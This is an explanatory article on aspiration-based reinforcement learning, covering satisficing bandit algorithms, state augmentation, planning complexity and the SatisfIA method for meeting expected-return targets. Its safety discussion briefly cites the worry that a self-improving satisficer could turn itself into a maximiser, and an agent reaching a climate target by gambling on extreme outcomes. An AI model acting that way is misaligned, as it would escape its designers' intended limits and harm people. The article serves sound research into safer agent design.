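# Aspiration-based reinforcement learning and its relation to risk-sensitive and target-based objectives

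## Decision processes, returns and the example used throughout

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making decisions in sequence, where each choice can affect later situations. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action. In the standard formulation, the agent looks for the way of acting that gives the largest total reward on average. In aspiration-based reinforcement learning, a designer instead specifies an amount of reward that is enough, and the agent tries to meet this target. This is an example of satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough rather than looking for the best.

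In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) build agents of this kind partly because they distrust maximisation. A reward function rarely captures everything its designer cares about, and an agent that maximises a flawed one may behave in ways nobody intended. Even without this concern, targets arise when a planner splits a large task into subtasks and delegates each one with a set amount to deliver.

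When outcomes depend on chance, "enough" is ambiguous. A lottery that pays 70 one time in ten and otherwise nothing meets a target of 7 on average, but misses it nine times out of ten. The designer decides which of these facts matters, and the choice greatly affects how hard planning is. In the sense used in computational complexity theory, planning is easy for a target on the expected total but hard for most targets on the distribution of the total.

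### The model and a two-day job

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step, which may be random. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The agent always observes the current state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the case where the agent sees only part of the state as a separate and far less tractable model.

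An episode runs from an initial state to a terminal state, where rewards stop. Dima and colleagues consider only finite, acyclic processes, in which an agent can never return to a state it has left, so every episode must end. Control theorists often minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which changes little besides the signs.

The running example is a two-day job, small enough to work by hand under any objective. On day one the agent has no choice and earns 0 or 6 with equal probability. On day two it can rest and earn 0, do steady work and earn 4, or gamble and earn 10 or 0 with equal probability, after which the episode ends. The process has three states (the start, day two and the end), and the day-two state does not include what the agent earned on day one. The target is usually 7.

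A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy picks one action at each step, while a randomised policy assigns probabilities to actions, such as 1/2 to rest and 1/2 to gamble. Either kind is Markov, or memoryless, if the choice depends only on the current state. In a history-dependent policy, the choice may also depend on what happened earlier. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) defines the history as everything the agent has observed before it acts, including past actions and rewards.

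The job has three deterministic Markov policies, one for each action on day two. It has nine deterministic history-dependent policies, because the agent can choose any of the three actions after a 0 and any of the three after a 6. The gap widens quickly as jobs get longer. If a job lasted 31 days and each day could pay either of two amounts, there would be 2³⁰ possible pay records by the last morning, about a billion. Learning history-dependent policies can therefore be intractable, so Ávila Pires and colleagues prefer to avoid searching among them.

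### Why the mean is easy

The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. Many authors multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward of 1 arriving after 15 steps counts as about 0.86 when γ is 0.99. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite. Murphy points out that one can set γ to 1 when the length of the episode is fixed and known. The plain sum is also the natural quantity for a target such as "7 in two days' pay".

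Fix a Markov policy. Let G be the return from the present step to the end of the episode, r the next reward, s′ the next state and G′ the return from s′ onwards, so that G = r + G′. Let V(s) be the expected value of G when the agent is in state s. Then

V(s) = E[G | s] = E[r | s] + E[G′ | s] = E[r + V(s′) | s].

We can split E[G | s] into two terms because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the terms depend on each other. We can then replace G′ with V(s′) because of the Markov property, which means that, given s′, what follows does not depend on the path that led there. The result is the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of its immediate successors.

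To maximise, one takes the best action at each state:

V*(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) },

where r(s, a) is the mean reward for action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, and the sum runs over the possible next states. In an acyclic process one sets V* to 0 at the terminal states and works backwards to the start, a procedure known as backward induction. The reward that the agent has already banked never appears. If that amount is c, then E[c + G] = c + E[G], and the same c goes onto the score of every available action, so it cannot change which of them is best.

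On day two of the two-day job, resting is worth 0, steady work 4 and gambling ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so the best action is to gamble. Day one adds an average of 3, so the highest expected return is 8. Always gambling produces returns of 0, 6, 10 and 16, each with probability 1/4. Replacing the maximum with the minimum in the calculation gives the lowest expected return, 3, which comes from always resting.

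Remembering day one's pay would not raise the highest expected return above 8. Every finite Markov decision process has at least one deterministic optimal policy, as Murphy notes, and that policy needs only the current state. Dima and colleagues use the more general fact that for any policy with memory, there is a memoryless policy with the same expected return. For example, suppose the agent rests after a 6 and gambles after a 0. Its return is 6 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4 and 10 with probability 1/4, so its mean return is 5.5. An agent that ignores day one's pay and tosses a fair coin to choose between resting and gambling also averages 5.5.

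### Carrying the past along: state augmentation

The two policies with mean 5.5 have different return distributions, however. The agent that tosses a coin ends with 0 or 6 with probability 3/8 each, and with 10 or 16 with probability 1/8 each, whereas the agent with memory never reaches 16. An agent does not need memory to achieve a given mean return, but memory can affect almost any other property of the distribution.

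The algebra fails for most nonlinear functions f that a designer might use to score a return, such as one that equals 1 if the return is at least 7 and 0 otherwise. E[f(c + G)] then does not separate into a part that depends on c and a part that the agent still controls, so the best action on day two may depend on the reward from day one. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, a 2026 paper on minimising risk rather than average cost, attributes the loss of the step-by-step equations to this nonlinearity and remedies it by making the accumulated cost part of the state.

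That remedy is state augmentation, which replaces each state s with a pair (s, y), where y is the total reward collected so far. This total starts at 0 and increases by r after each reward r. State augmentation then replaces the original rewards with a single reward of f(y) at the end of the episode. The expected value of f(return) is now an ordinary expected return in a larger process, so backward induction works again. In the two-day job, the single day-two state splits into (day two, 0) and (day two, 6), and the nine history-dependent policies of the original job are the nine deterministic Markov policies of the enlarged one.

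In longer problems, the reward so far, y, leaves out most of the history. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that some optimal policy still depends only on the current state and y for a wide family of risk-sensitive objectives, those that can be written as a weighted average of the quantiles of the return.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) credits the idea to Bäuerle and Ott, who used it in 2011 to optimise an average over the worst outcomes, and describes its later extension to general utility functions and other risk measures. Ávila Pires and colleagues add that Kreps outlined a similar statistic for undiscounted problems in 1977. Their version, which they call the stock, also handles discounting. After a reward r, the stock c becomes (c + r)/γ. The designer may choose its starting value. With γ = 1 and a starting stock of −7, the stock is the agent's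 distance from the target, and a final value of 0 or more means the agent has met the target.

Augmentation also requires care in how rewards are written down. Planners who care only about the mean return often replace a random reward with its average, which leaves that mean unchanged. *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that such simplifications of the reward function give wrong values when the objective is sensitive to risk. For example, replacing the reward from the day-two gamble with its average of 5 would keep the mean return from always gambling at 8, but would change the possible returns from 0, 6, 10 and 16 to 5 and 11. The paper instead adds states, so that the reward in each state is a fixed number and the sequence of rewards keeps its original probabilities.

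The more values y can take, the more states augmentation adds. Thirty days of whole-number payments between 0 and 10 allow at most 301 different sums, which is manageable. But suppose day one pays 0 or 1, day two 0 or 2, day three 0 or 4, and so on, with the larger payment doubling each day. After thirty days, every combination of payments gives a different sum, so there are more than a billion sums, even though the largest single payment has only nine digits. Rounding can reduce the number of sums but loses some accuracy. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* rounds every reward up to a multiple of a small fixed unit.

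### What "hard" means

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. Length means the number of digits needed to write the problem down, which is why the doubling payments matter. An algorithm is pseudo-polynomial if its running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers in the input but not in their number of digits. Planning on the augmented state with whole-number rewards and a fixed number of days is typically pseudo-polynomial, so it is fast when the payments are small but can be impractically slow when they are large.

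Maximising the ordinary expected return takes polynomial time. For an acyclic process, backward induction does it in one pass over the possible transitions. Processes that run for ever need another argument, which Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013) give for discounted costs in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*. They turn the Bellman equation into a linear program, which optimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, in this case one for each state-action pair. General algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time.

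The named classes concern questions with a yes or no answer, so one first turns "find the best policy" into "is there a policy that scores at least this much?". Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, set out the classes that come up most in planning:

| Class | Questions it contains |
|---|---|
| P | An algorithm can answer them in polynomial time. |
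| NP | Whenever the answer is yes, there is a short proof that one can check in polynomial time. Example: do some of these numbers add up to exactly 1,000? |
| PP | The answer turns on whether more than half of a huge number of cases succeed. Example: do most ways of assigning true and false to its variables make this formula true? |
| PSPACE | An algorithm can answer them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. |
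| EXP | An algorithm can answer them in exponential time. |

Each class contains the ones above it. A single successful case proves a yes answer for a problem in NP. PP suits questions about whether a majority of cases succeed, such as whether an event is more likely than not, and a single success is very little evidence of that. A problem is hard for a class (NP-hard, for example) if one can translate every problem in the class into it, so that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of them. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class.

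P is provably smaller than EXP, so an EXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. Most researchers conjecture that the classes in between, such as PSPACE, are also larger than P, but no one has proved it. A fast exact algorithm for a PSPACE-hard problem would disprove that conjecture. PSPACE-hardness does not rule out solving small or easy instances, or finding good approximations.

The difficulty of a planning problem also depends on how the problem is described. Deciding whether some plan reaches a goal with at least a given probability is P-complete if the input lists every state, and EXP-complete if it describes the states compactly through true-or-false variables. Twenty such variables are enough to describe about a million states. The objective alone can also make planning hard. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) shows that planning to keep an accumulated cost within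 a budget is PSPACE-hard even in acyclic processes, where backward induction finds the lowest mean cost in a single pass.

### Asking for 7

Suppose the agent with the two-day job needs 7. Someone who does the job repeatedly and pools the proceeds cares whether the return averages 7. Someone who owes 7 on the second evening, and will lose the house if the payment is even one coin short, cares about the probability that the return is at least 7, and may want to maximize that probability or just keep it above some agreed level. Someone who can borrow the difference at a price also cares how far the return falls below 7 when it falls short.

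## The aspiration level as a yardstick for learning

The oldest use of an aspiration level is to evaluate past actions, whereas a planner uses a target to evaluate future ones. The learner compares the reward from its latest action with a level that counts as good enough, and becomes more or less inclined to repeat the action. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing in the 1950s as a theory of how people and animals choose when they lack the resources to find the best option. Judging an action this way requires no model of the environment and no estimate of the rewards other actions would have produced.

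### Repeating what worked

Bush and Mosteller put this kind of learning into a formula in 1955, and Macy and Flache adapted the formula to two-player games in 2002. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) replicates and analyses the adapted model.

One of the games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither player could gain by changing only their own choice.

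After each play, a player with aspiration level A first computes a stimulus,

s = (payoff − A) / (largest possible value of |payoff − A|),

which lies between −1 and 1. If p is the probability with which the player chose the action just taken, and l is a learning rate between 0 and 1, then

new p = p + l × s × (1 − p) if s ≥ 0, and
new p = p + l × s × p if s < 0.

Suppose that A is 2, l is 0.5 and both players cooperate with probability 0.5. If both happen to cooperate, each earns 3. The largest possible distance from the aspiration is 2, so the stimulus is (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5, and the probability of cooperating rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. The same arithmetic gives the other three cases:

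| Player | Other player | Payoff | Stimulus | Player's new probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| defects | cooperates | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| defects | defects | 1 | −0.5 | 0.625 |

Mutual defection disappoints both players, which makes them more cooperative. When one cooperates and the other defects, both become less cooperative, the defector because defecting was rewarded and the cooperator because cooperating was not.

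If both players cooperate with the same probability p, these pushes cancel on average when p² + p = 1/2, which gives p ≈ 0.37. Izquierdo and colleagues find that slow learners can hover around this point for a long time. But players who both cooperate with certainty earn 3 every round and stop changing. Each round of mutual cooperation moves both players' probabilities a quarter of the remaining way to 1. Starting from 0.5, the two have about one chance in 120 of cooperating in every round from the first, and a pair that fails will get more chances. Fast learners therefore soon lock into cooperation. This outcome is fragile, however, since occasional mistakes in carrying out a choice can change the dynamics dramatically.

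### Where the aspiration comes from

The aspiration of 2 was an arbitrary choice, but it affects which outcomes satisfy both players. With an aspiration of 0.5, mutual defection would also satisfy both, and they could lock into that instead. With 3.5, no outcome would satisfy both.

Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, hold aspirations fixed during play but require them to be consistent, so that each player's aspiration equals their long-run average payoff from the resulting behaviour. They also require the outcome to survive small random disturbances. Players can then generally reach any pair of actions that is Pareto-efficient (no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other) and individually rational (neither player gets less than they could secure alone). Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's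 dilemma always qualifies, even though it is not a Nash equilibrium.

The players never learn that defecting pays more because a defector's gain soon disappears. Suppose both have been cooperating, with aspirations near 3, and one of them tries defecting. She earns 4 and becomes more inclined to defect again. Her partner earns 0 from cooperating, so he too becomes more inclined to defect. Soon both defect and earn 1, which disappoints them and pushes them back towards cooperation. This resembles strategic players punishing a cheat, although neither player knows the other's payoffs or tries to predict the other's choices. It depends on the same two people meeting repeatedly. If a defector met a new partner each time, she would keep the gain, and defection would spread.

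Aspirations can also change with experience. In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001), players keep their aspirations fixed for a round of many plays, then adjust them according to the gap between the round's average payoff and their aspirations. Every steady state in which each player sticks to one action is individually rational, and is either Pareto-efficient or a "protected" Nash equilibrium, roughly one in which a player who deviates cannot hurt the other. Mutual defection is protected in this sense, so some starting aspirations lead to cooperation and others to defection.

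In 1998, Karandikar and colleagues studied a rule that adjusts aspirations after every play. A player repeats an action if its payoff met the aspiration, and otherwise switches with some probability below one. The new aspiration is a weighted average of the old one and the latest payoff, and a random shock occasionally moves it. According to Izquierdo and colleagues, mutual cooperation is a common long-run outcome in this family of models, and in some settings the only one.

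*Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002) applies the same rule to bargaining, where the mechanism is easier to see. One player either offers an equal split, worth 2 to each, or demands 3 and leaves 1 for the other, who can reject that demand and leave both with nothing. Napel proves that rejection almost disappears in the long run if shocks are rare and aspirations move slowly, though the result does not imply that the fair split is more likely than the unfair one. Two players stuck in disagreement have aspirations of 0, and a single upward shock can make one of them switch to an action that gives both more than they aspire to. To return to disagreement, they would have to keep disagreeing until both aspirations fell to 0 again, and one of them will almost certainly switch before then. In a simulation of 20 million periods, with shocks in 5% of them and fairly quick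 adjustment, the players disagreed only 1.5% of the time.

Players may instead take their aspirations from what their peers earn. Cooperation can emerge and last in such models too.

### Stopping once an arm is good enough

The results on games describe where learning ends, but not how much reward the learner loses on the way. Research on multi-armed bandits measures this loss. A bandit is a decision process with a single state, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward whose mean it does not know.

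Suppose someone does the two-day job over and over, without knowing what the options on day two pay on average. Day one brings in 3 on average, so an overall average of 7 requires 4 from day two. The true means are 0 for resting, 4 for steady work and 5 for gambling. Ordinary regret is the expected total shortfall from the best arm, so each rest adds 5 to it and each day of steady work adds 1. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, measure the shortfall from a fixed level S instead. If A_t is the arm chosen at step t and μ(A_t) its mean, the satisficing regret after T steps is

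E[ Σ max{S − μ(A_t), 0} ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

With S = 4, each rest adds 4, while steady work and gambling add nothing. The level applies to an arm's mean, not to single payoffs, so a gamble adds nothing even when it yields 0.

Ordinary regret grows without limit for standard algorithms because the learner has no fixed standard to compare the arms with. An arm that did badly in its first few trials may still be the best one, so the learner has to keep retesting it. UCB1, for example, always picks the arm with the highest optimistic score, which is the arm's average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as the arm is tried more often. Over T rounds, it chooses each inferior arm a number of times proportional to log T.

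A known level S removes the need for endless retesting if at least one arm has a mean above it. If an arm's mean lies Δ below S, the probability that its average after n trials is still at or above S is at most exp(−nΔ²/2), for rewards on a suitable scale. These probabilities add up to at most 2/Δ² over all n, so the expected number of times the arm's average reaches S is limited, however long the learner runs. By the same reasoning, the best arm's average falls below S only a limited number of times. If the learner explores at random whenever no arm's average reaches S, it picks each bad arm in those steps as often as the best arm on average, so the number of such steps is limited too.

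SAT-UCB, the algorithm of Michel and colleagues, is built on this argument. After trying each arm once, it applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the average reward of some arm is at least S, pick such an arm.
2. If the optimistic score of some arm is at least S, pick at random among the arms for which this holds.
3. Otherwise, pick the arm with the highest optimistic score, as UCB1 does.

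If the best mean exceeds S by Δ*, the satisficing regret is at most the sum of Δ + 2/Δ + 7Δ/(Δ*)² over the arms that fall short of S. Dividing all pay in the repeated job by 10 puts rewards between 0 and 1. Resting then falls short by 0.4 and gambling exceeds the level by 0.1, so the bound is about 285, or 2,854 in the original pay. This bound holds however many times the job is repeated, but it is large, mainly because gambling exceeds the level by so little. Michel and colleagues show that a term of order 1/Δ is unavoidable, but leave open whether the term with Δ* is too.

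A learner can have bounded satisficing regret and still have very high ordinary regret. A worker who settles on steady work meets the level every time but loses 1 per job compared with gambling, so ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of jobs. If no arm exceeds S, satisficing regret generally grows in proportion to T, but SAT-UCB keeps ordinary regret logarithmic, as UCB1 does.

These results contradict an earlier claim by Reverdy and colleagues that satisficing regret must grow logarithmically. According to Michel and colleagues, the earlier proof relies on a theorem about learners that have to find every arm above S, although satisficing requires only one. Their simulations used twenty arms with means from 0 to 0.95. With S = 0.8, SAT-UCB's satisficing regret levelled off while UCB1's kept growing. With S = 1, which no arm reaches, SAT-UCB usually did slightly worse than UCB1.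 A variant called SAT-UCB+, which skips the random exploration in rule 2, did best with S = 0.8, but nobody has proved a constant bound for it.

The bound becomes useless when bad arms can lie arbitrarily close to S, for example when the arms are all the prices a shop might charge. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) extends constant satisficing regret to such problems with an algorithm called SELECT. In each round, SELECT runs an ordinary bandit algorithm for a while to find a candidate arm, tries the candidate a set number of times, and then keeps choosing it until the data cast doubt on whether its mean reaches S. It then starts a new round. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) uses similar rounds for problems in which each choice also consumes a limited resource.

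### From arms to policies

Treating each policy in a full decision process as an arm would give a bound that grows exponentially with the number of states, because the number of policies does. In *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Markov Decision Processes*, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2025) avoid this exponential growth for processes that never end and in which the learner can always get from any state to any other. They judge a policy by its average reward per step. If the two-day job restarts each time it ends, 7 per job is an average of 3.5 a day.

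The SAT-RL algorithm estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from data and computes the best policy for the estimated process. If that policy's estimated average reward reaches the aspiration level, the learner follows it until it has visited all the states that the policy keeps returning to. If not, the learner collects more data on every action in every state. Then it updates the estimates and repeats.

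If some policy exceeds the aspiration level, the expected regret relative to that level stays below a constant. This constant is larger when there are more states and actions, when travel between states takes longer, and when the gap between the best policy and the level is smaller. A second algorithm from Hajiabolhassan and Ortner adds a fallback for levels that no policy exceeds, with ordinary regret bounded as for UCRL2, a standard learning algorithm for decision processes. These guarantees concern expected values. When rewards are random, the total collected over T steps deviates from its mean by order √T, so no algorithm can keep the shortfall in actual reward below a constant. In the research plan *Proposal PAT6918624*, Ortner hopes to replace the dependence on the size of the process with something more specific to the problem.

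### Targets that drive exploration

Takahashi and his collaborators at Tokyo Denki University have developed a simpler rule, Risk-sensitive Satisficing (RS), over the past decade. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse what it does when the target is out of reach. RS gives each arm the score

(share of all trials spent on the arm) × (average reward of the arm − S)

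and picks the arm with the highest score. If some arm's average exceeds S, the score favours arms that have done well over many trials. If every arm falls short, all scores are negative, and a rarely tried arm gets a score close to zero, so the learner explores.

Multiplying every score by the total number of trials preserves their order and turns each score into the sum of (reward − S) over the arm's trials. In the repeated job with S = 4.5, each gamble adds 0.5 to its sum on average, while each day of steady work subtracts 0.5. Only gambling's sum can keep growing, so a learner stuck on steady work eventually leaves it. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved in 2019 that even the ordinary regret of RS stays finite if S lies between the best mean and the second best. However, a learner who does not yet know the means can hardly be sure of choosing such a level.

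If S is instead 6, more than any option pays on average, each trial lowers the chosen option's sum by an average of 6 for resting, 2 for steady work and 1 for gambling. The learner always picks the option whose sum is least negative, which keeps the three sums roughly equal, so in the long run it rests 10% of the time, works steadily 30% of the time and gambles 60% of the time. It never stops exploring, and on average it earns 0.8 less per job than it would by always gambling.

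Shinriki and colleagues also show that S acts in RS much like a Bayesian prior expectation. Adding S to each score leaves the ranking unchanged and gives (1 − share) × S + share × average, an estimate that starts at S and moves towards the data as the arm's share of the trials grows. If the learner abandons an arm, that arm's share shrinks and the estimate drifts back to S, even though the learner keeps all its data. In a simulation with S = 0.6, the estimate for an abandoned arm that gave a reward 20% of the time drifted back to 0.6. The authors suggest looking for the same effect in animals by varying how much food the animals need.

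They lower S towards the average of the current best arm as evidence builds up that the others are worse, to prevent endless exploration. They compared the methods by ordinary regret in 1,000 simulated problems with eight arms. With S halfway between the two best means, plain RS did better than SAT-UCB+. With S = 1, the highest possible reward, the regret of plain RS grew linearly, but adjusted RS did better than SAT-UCB+. The adjustment has no proven guarantee, and the tests cover only rewards of 0 or 1 with fixed probabilities.

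Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, extend RS to problems with many states. Their method, RS2, chooses actions for a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained to estimate Q(s, a), the highest expected return achievable after taking action a in state s. The designer sets one target for the whole episode, and RS2 derives an aspiration for each state:

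aspiration = β × target + (1 − β) × (highest Q in that state).

Here β is the shortfall of the average return over the last 100 episodes from the target, as a fraction of the target. In CartPole, a task in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, the target was 195. At an average of 97.5, β is 0.5. At 195 or more, β is 0, so the aspiration equals the highest Q and exploration declines.

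RS2 learned CartPole faster than both a plain DQN and a DQN with a standard bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. In a navigation task with a hard-to-reach reward, it averaged a return of 0.8 by episode 100,000, while the DQN with the bonus took about 200,000 episodes to reach a similar level. RS2 then narrowed its exploration, but the DQN with the bonus did not, even after reaching that level.

### Good enough first, optimal later

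Çiftçi (2025), in *Sat-EnQ*, uses an aspiration to stabilise learning. Ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The maximum tends to select whichever estimate is too high, and the error then spreads to earlier states. Sat-EnQ caps it:

r + γ min{max Q(s′, a′), B(s′) + m}.

B(s′) is a running estimate of the returns the agent has obtained from s′, and m is a small margin, set to 0.5. The cap therefore rises as the agent improves. Four small networks learn with this cap, and a larger network then learns to reproduce their average. The final stage is ordinary training without the cap. Çiftçi proves that capping a random quantity at a fixed level cannot increase its variance, because capping never moves two values further apart.

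On a version of CartPole, Sat-EnQ averaged a return of 354 against 249 for a DQN, with 3.8 times less variance between runs. None of its runs ended below half the best possible return, while half of the DQN's runs did. On Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed arm and rewards are rare, Sat-EnQ scored the minimum of −500 every time, while the DQN succeeded in 95% of runs. Çiftçi attributes this failure to cautious estimates, which discourage the exploration needed to find the reward.

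The good results need replication. Çiftçi gives ten runs per experiment as the default but reports failure rates of 5% and 35%, which ten runs cannot produce. The training objective has a second term meant to discourage values above the cap, but as printed this term penalises values below the cap.

### Reinforcing, stopping and setting the goal

An aspiration of 4 for day two of the job can thus play different roles. A Bush-Mosteller learner uses it to sort payoffs into good and bad. It gambles more after a gamble that pays 10 and less after one that pays 0, but the rule does not aim for an average of 4. A SAT-UCB learner uses the aspiration to decide when to stop exploring. It may keep either steady work or gambling, and earning more than 4 does no harm. RS2 also uses its target to decide how much to explore, but it still learns estimates of the highest achievable return.

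An aspiration can also define the goal itself. If a designer asks for an average return of exactly 7, an average of 8 misses the target just as an average of 6 does. The difference between an exact target and a minimum threshold matters in the dispute over whether satisficers are safe, because a learner that stops at any policy that is "good enough" may stop at the one with the highest return.

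## Making the expected return equal a target

An expectation aspiration is the goal of making the expected return equal a given value. Dumas (2023) introduced this goal in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, during an internship under Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Heitzig now leads SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximise.

Making the expected return equal a target differs from most other forms of satisficing. *Algorithms for Satisficing in Reinforcement Learning* (Michel, 2024), for example, accepts any policy whose average reward is above a set level, even the one with the highest average. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a post that summarises the 2023 work, quotes Stuart Armstrong's warning that a self-improving satisficer has "an extremely easy way to reach its satisficing goal", by turning itself into a maximiser. When the target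 is exact, this works only if the target is the maximum.

An exact target also allows the "reward" to measure something that is neither good nor bad in itself. *Aspiration-based designs 2: Formal framework, basic algorithm*, the post that sets out SatisfIA's planning method, gives global mean temperature and a client's body mass as examples. Its main example is a household that eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep about 5 in reserve. If x apples are left, the household asks its robot to buy 26 − x on average. Some trips bring too many apples and others too few, but the errors roughly cancel over many weeks if single trips do not vary too much.

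### Which targets an agent can meet

Let V_min(s) and V_max(s) be the lowest and highest expected returns that any policy can achieve from state s to the end of the episode. The range between them is the feasibility interval of s. In a finite, acyclic process with a correct model, some policy makes the expected return equal the target T if and only if T lies in the feasibility interval of the start state.

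One direction follows from the definitions, since no policy can average more than the highest value or less than the lowest. For the other direction, suppose that T lies in the interval, and calculate how far up it lies:

p = (T − V_min) / (V_max − V_min).

Before the episode starts, the agent randomly chooses one policy to follow for the whole episode: the maximising policy with probability p, or the minimising policy with probability 1 − p. Its expected return is p × V_max + (1 − p) × V_min, which equals the target T. If V_max = V_min, every policy has expected return T.

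The two-day job has a feasibility interval from 3 to 8, so a target of 7 gives p = 0.8. The agent gambles on day two with probability 0.8 and otherwise rests. Its return is 0 or 6 with probability 0.3 each, and 10 or 16 with probability 0.2 each, which averages 7.

A planner can find the interval by running backward induction twice, once with the maximum and once with the minimum. Planning for a target on the expected return is therefore about as easy as maximising it. The theorem also covers targets on the probability of ending in an acceptable state, because that probability equals the expected return when the only reward is 1 for ending in such a state.

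The lottery in the proof is a terrible way to pursue most targets, though. An agent that used it to restore the pre-industrial climate, measured by global mean temperature, might randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that make the expected temperature equal the pre-industrial one.

The agent could instead randomise independently at each step, taking the maximising action with some fixed probability and the minimising action otherwise. As that probability rises from 0 to 1, the expected return moves continuously from V_min to V_max, so some probability must give T. The SatisfIA post objects that it is unclear how to compute this probability. With a known model, repeatedly halving the range would find it to any desired accuracy, using one backward pass per trial value. More seriously, every action would still be an extreme one.

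### Subtracting and rescaling

To act moderately, an agent needs to track how much of its target return remains at each step. The obvious method, which Dumas calls a hard update, is to subtract each reward from the target as it arrives. If the agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ, it also divides the remainder by γ.

Hard updates miss the target in the two-day job. With a target of 7, an agent that earns 6 on day one has 1 left to aim for. It can average exactly 1 on day two, for example by working steadily with probability 1/4 and resting otherwise, so its total averages 7. An agent that earns 0 on day one still has 7 to aim for, but it can average at most 5 on day two, by gambling. The expected return is therefore (7 + 5)/2 = 6, which is 1 below the target.

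When the target is low, the mean return can exceed it. With a target of 3, an agent that has earned 6 cannot lower its return, so it rests and ends with 6, while an agent that has earned 0 can average exactly 3, which makes the overall mean 4.5. Dumas gives a similar example in which an agent with a target of 10 may receive 15 at its first step, and averages 12.5 overall.

In each case the remaining target falls outside the next state's feasibility interval. Rescaling prevents this by passing on the target's relative position in the interval instead of the amount still missing. In the two-day job, 7 lies 80% of the way from 3 to 8. The feasibility interval for day two runs from 0 to 5, so the agent aims for 4, which is 80% of the way along it, whatever it earned on day one. It can do this by working steadily every time, which gives a return of 4 or 10 with equal probability and a mean of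 7.

The general rule uses the feasibility interval of an action as well as that of a state. The lowest and highest expected returns after taking action a in state s are

Q_min(s, a) = E[r + V_min(s′)] and Q_max(s, a) = E[r + V_max(s′)].

Suppose that the agent takes action a while aiming for an expected return of x from this step onwards, with x somewhere in that interval. The relative position of x is

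λ = (x − Q_min(s, a)) / (Q_max(s, a) − Q_min(s, a)).

Once the agent sees the next state s′, it sets its new aspiration at the same relative position there:

x′ = V_min(s′) + λ × (V_max(s′) − V_min(s′)).

The new aspiration is always feasible because λ lies between 0 and 1. To check that the average is right, note that the agent computes λ before it knows the reward or the next state, so λ is a constant inside the expectation:

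E[r + x′] = (1 − λ) × E[r + V_min(s′)] + λ × E[r + V_max(s′)]
= (1 − λ) × Q_min(s, a) + λ × Q_max(s, a) = x.

So if the agent meets its new aspiration on average from every possible next state, it also meets the old one. At a terminal state, the only feasible aspiration is 0, which the agent meets by doing nothing. Working backwards from there proves that the agent meets its original target.

The formula for x′ does not include the reward just received. Rewards enter only through Q_min and Q_max, which include the average reward of the step. Good and bad luck therefore average out over many episodes, but the agent does not compensate for them within an episode. For example, it does not aim higher on day two if it earned nothing on day one, or lower if it earned 6. When nothing is random, the interval for the action is the interval for the next state shifted up by r, so rescaling gives x′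 = x − r, the same as subtraction.

Policies that meet the same target for expected return can have very different return distributions. Steady work and the lottery in the proof both average 7, though neither ever returns exactly 7. The standard deviation of the return is 3 for steady work and about 5.7 for the lottery.

### Choosing between actions

On day one of the two-day job the agent has no choice of action. Where it does have a choice, the SatisfIA algorithm goes through the following steps in each state:

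1. For each action, take the point in the action's feasibility interval that is closest to the current aspiration. This is the aspiration for that action.
2. Pick one action whose aspiration is at or below the current one, and one whose aspiration is at or above it.
3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make their aspirations average to the current one.
4. Take the chosen action, observe the next state, and rescale the aspiration for that action.

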